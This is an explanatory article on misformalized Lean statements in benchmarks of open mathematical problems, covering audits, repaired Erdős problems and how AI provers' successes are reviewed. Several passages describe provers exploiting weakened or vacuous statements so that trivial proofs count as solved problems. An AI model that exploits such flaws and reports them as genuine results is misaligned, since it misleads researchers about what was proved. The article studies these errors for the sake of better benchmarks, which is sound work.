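A similar misunderstanding led to a new result on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, which asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The system settled a version for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, researchers formalized it, and the system proved that the counterexample was correct.

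### A statement before and after repair

*Formal Conjectures* gives an example of an error that AlphaProof helped to expose. Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours with which one can colour its vertices so that joined vertices always differ. The infinite sizes involved are ℵ₀, the size of the natural numbers, and the next two, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. Erdős asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ can have only subgraphs of chromatic number ℵ₀ on any ℵ₁ of its vertices. An internal draft expressed this last condition as follows:

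```lean
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀
```

The corrected version changes one symbol:

```lean
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀
```

No graph of this kind can satisfy the draft condition. When ℵ₁ vertices are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, at least one colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them, because a countable union of countable sets is countable. Vertices of the same colour are never joined, so these ℵ₁ vertices form a subgraph that needs only one colour, but the draft condition requires exactly ℵ₀. The corrected version allows fewer colours, so this argument no longer settles the question.

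As with problem 124, the error came from the source. Erdős and Hajnal wrote "at most ℵ₀", in symbols, in a 1968 paper, but Erdős left this out of a paper a year later. The ambiguity became clear only after AlphaProof and commenters on Bloom's website found trivial solutions to different readings.

The flaw in Problem 728 is easier to see. The original problem was to determine whether, for all positive ε and C, there are numbers a, b and n such that a and b exceed εn, a + b exceeds n + C log n, and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. If ε is below 1, choosing a = b = n meets every condition once n is large enough, since both factorial products become n!·n!. The repaired statement excludes this choice for large n by requiring a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a constant C′ greater than C. It also restricts the question to small ε.

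Fixing such a flaw does not necessarily make a problem very hard. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists problem 728 among the Erdős problems that AI solved around January 2026, and describes it as a minor open problem solvable by known methods.

Questions that ask for a value create another weakness, because the solver supplies part of the statement. If the question is "1/2 · 2 = ?" and the answer can be of any number type, Lean accepts both 1 and 0, because division of natural numbers rounds down. *Formal Conjectures* now fixes the answer's type in advance. Lean still can't check whether an answer is informative. If the question asks for the smallest n with some property, a solver could define its answer as "the smallest n with this property", and a person would have to reject it.

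### How many statements are wrong

AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and refute the statements in *Formal Conjectures*. The paper reports that people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations, not new mathematics. Contributors then correct the statements for the next run, and sometimes Bloom clarifies the wording on his website. Frozen versions of the benchmark keep their errors until the next release so that scores stay comparable.

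Of the 291 misformalizations contributors had fixed, 252 came from translation, 23 from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source. The paper doesn't report how many a prover exposed, and nobody appears to have published such a count.

An audit of 100 statements gives a better idea of how many errors remain. It covered a benchmark set drawn from everything in the collection except the open problems and found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker ones had a trivial shortcut.

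Even three weakened statements in 100 could matter, because provers resolve few open problems. At that rate, the 353 conjectures given to AlphaProof Nexus would include about 11 weakened statements, more than the nine it resolved. The comparison is rough because half of the audited statements were textbook results, tests and other supporting material, and three errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 8%.

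### Testing the definition of a sequence

Tsoukalas and colleagues also had Gemini formalize 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence produces the right opening terms. This check catches a wrong definition but not a misstated conjecture. If Gemini defined a sequence correctly but left out the conjecture's restriction to primes greater than 3, every test would still pass.

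The system proved 44 conjectures that, according to a manual review, were correctly formalized and previously unproved. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) takes this to mean that the reviewers checked 44 solutions and found no misformalizations. The original wording could also mean that they had already discarded others, so it doesn't establish an error rate of zero.

*OEIS Open* turned the same 492 statements into a benchmark for general language models, with no further review. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per statement. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100, with $200 per statement. Adamczewski thinks it likely that some statements are misformalized and that these are easier to resolve. Such errors could inflate all the scores, but he argues that the benchmark can still be used to compare models because the errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly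 over another.

A second checker, Comparator, reduced Claude Opus 4.8's total to 144. It rejected solutions that SafeVerify had accepted for five conjectures whose Lean files had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs for which SafeVerify had run out of time or memory.

Adamczewski expects fewer formalization errors in conjectures about whole numbers, because they avoid the long chains of definitions that other fields need. But Lean's treatment of zero, subtraction and division can cause trouble with whole numbers. The size of a counterexample can help reviewers judge a refutation. A forgotten degenerate case would usually show up at n = 0 or n = 1, but the model's counterexample to Zhi-Wei Sun's conjecture about the remainders of the numbers 2ᵏ − k is n = 550,172. A low price is less useful for judging a refutation, since most of these conjectures have probably received little attention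 and some may be easy.

### Expert selection and hostile reviewers

*FrontierMath Erdős* is the only collection discussed here whose statements were selected by the person who maintains the informal problem list, Bloom. Of its 68 conjectures, 50 come from *Formal Conjectures*, where Bloom chose the version that best represented each problem. A translation system produced the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original. If a problem was not well posed, he chose the question closest to its spirit, usually the hardest one.

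The results support this approach. Five models attempted every conjecture with a budget of $300 each, and only GPT-6 Astra resolved any, proving one and refuting another. It resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. If many statements had a trivial flaw, these models would probably have found some of those flaws. However, failed attempts can't rule out a wrongly formalized statement that is just as hard as the intended one.

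In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) replaced the expert with AI reviewers. Their benchmark has 200 research problems, of which 110 were solved during 2026 and 90 are still open. They took 93 of the statements unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*, adapted 47 and wrote 60 new ones. One AI agent compared each statement with its source, and another looked for ways to attack it through Lean's behaviour. Each problem could go through up to two rounds of repair.

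At the end, both reviewers approved 139 statements without reservations. Only one reviewer noted a minor issue in 38 others, and both did in the remaining 23, but none of these issues required a further correction. These final verdicts don't measure how many errors remain, because the reviewers are AI models, which can share blind spots, and the fidelity reviewer can't detect an error in the source itself, like the one in problem 124.

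Yao and colleagues also ran four standard automated tactics on all 200 statements, and the tactics didn't prove or refute any of them. This test is a good filter for the crudest flaws. It would catch `cubes_vacuous`, because Lean's arithmetic tactic `omega` finds the contradiction immediately, but would probably miss `cubes_weak`, whose proof needs a step about cubes that `omega` can't make.

For 75 of the solved problems, Yao and colleagues compiled a complete Lean proof of the statement with the right answer filled in. Those statements can't be false, but some could be weaker than the original problem. For the open problems, they assume that if Lean accepts a solution, "a statement error is the likelier explanation", so they suspend the problem until someone has reviewed the statement.

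### False successes and useful errors

If a developer announces every accepted proof as a solved problem, statement exploits are counted as successes. These false successes can be a large share of the total even when the collection was carefully prepared. Suppose 970 of 1,000 open conjectures are formalized faithfully and 30 are weakened, and a prover resolves 1% of the faithful ones and 80% of the weakened ones. It produces about 10 real solutions and 24 exploits, so 71% of its announced successes are false.

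If reviewers read the statement after each success, they can use the same 24 exploits to find errors in the formalizations. They need to read only 34 of the 1,000 statements to find most of the weakened ones. After they correct those, six weakened statements remain. If a better prover later resolves 5% of the faithful statements and half of those six, only about 6% of its successes are false.

*Formal Conjectures* favours this second use and treats detecting flawed statements as valuable in itself. This use saves human labour more than computing power. AlphaProof Nexus spent a few hundred dollars on each problem it solved, but it also searched through hundreds of problems that it failed to solve.

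Statements that have been through such a process are useful when somebody announces a major result, because they predate the proof, so nobody could have tailored them to it. Researchers used existing statements from the collection to confirm the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, changing only technical details such as imports and notation.

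A prover mainly exposes errors that make a statement easy to settle, either by proving a weakened statement or by refuting a false one. In the audit of 100 statements, half of the 14 errors left a problem at least as hard as the original. A prover would be no more likely to expose those errors than to solve the intended problems. If it did settle one of those statements, the proof would be long and difficult, and only a comparison with the source would show that it answered a different question.
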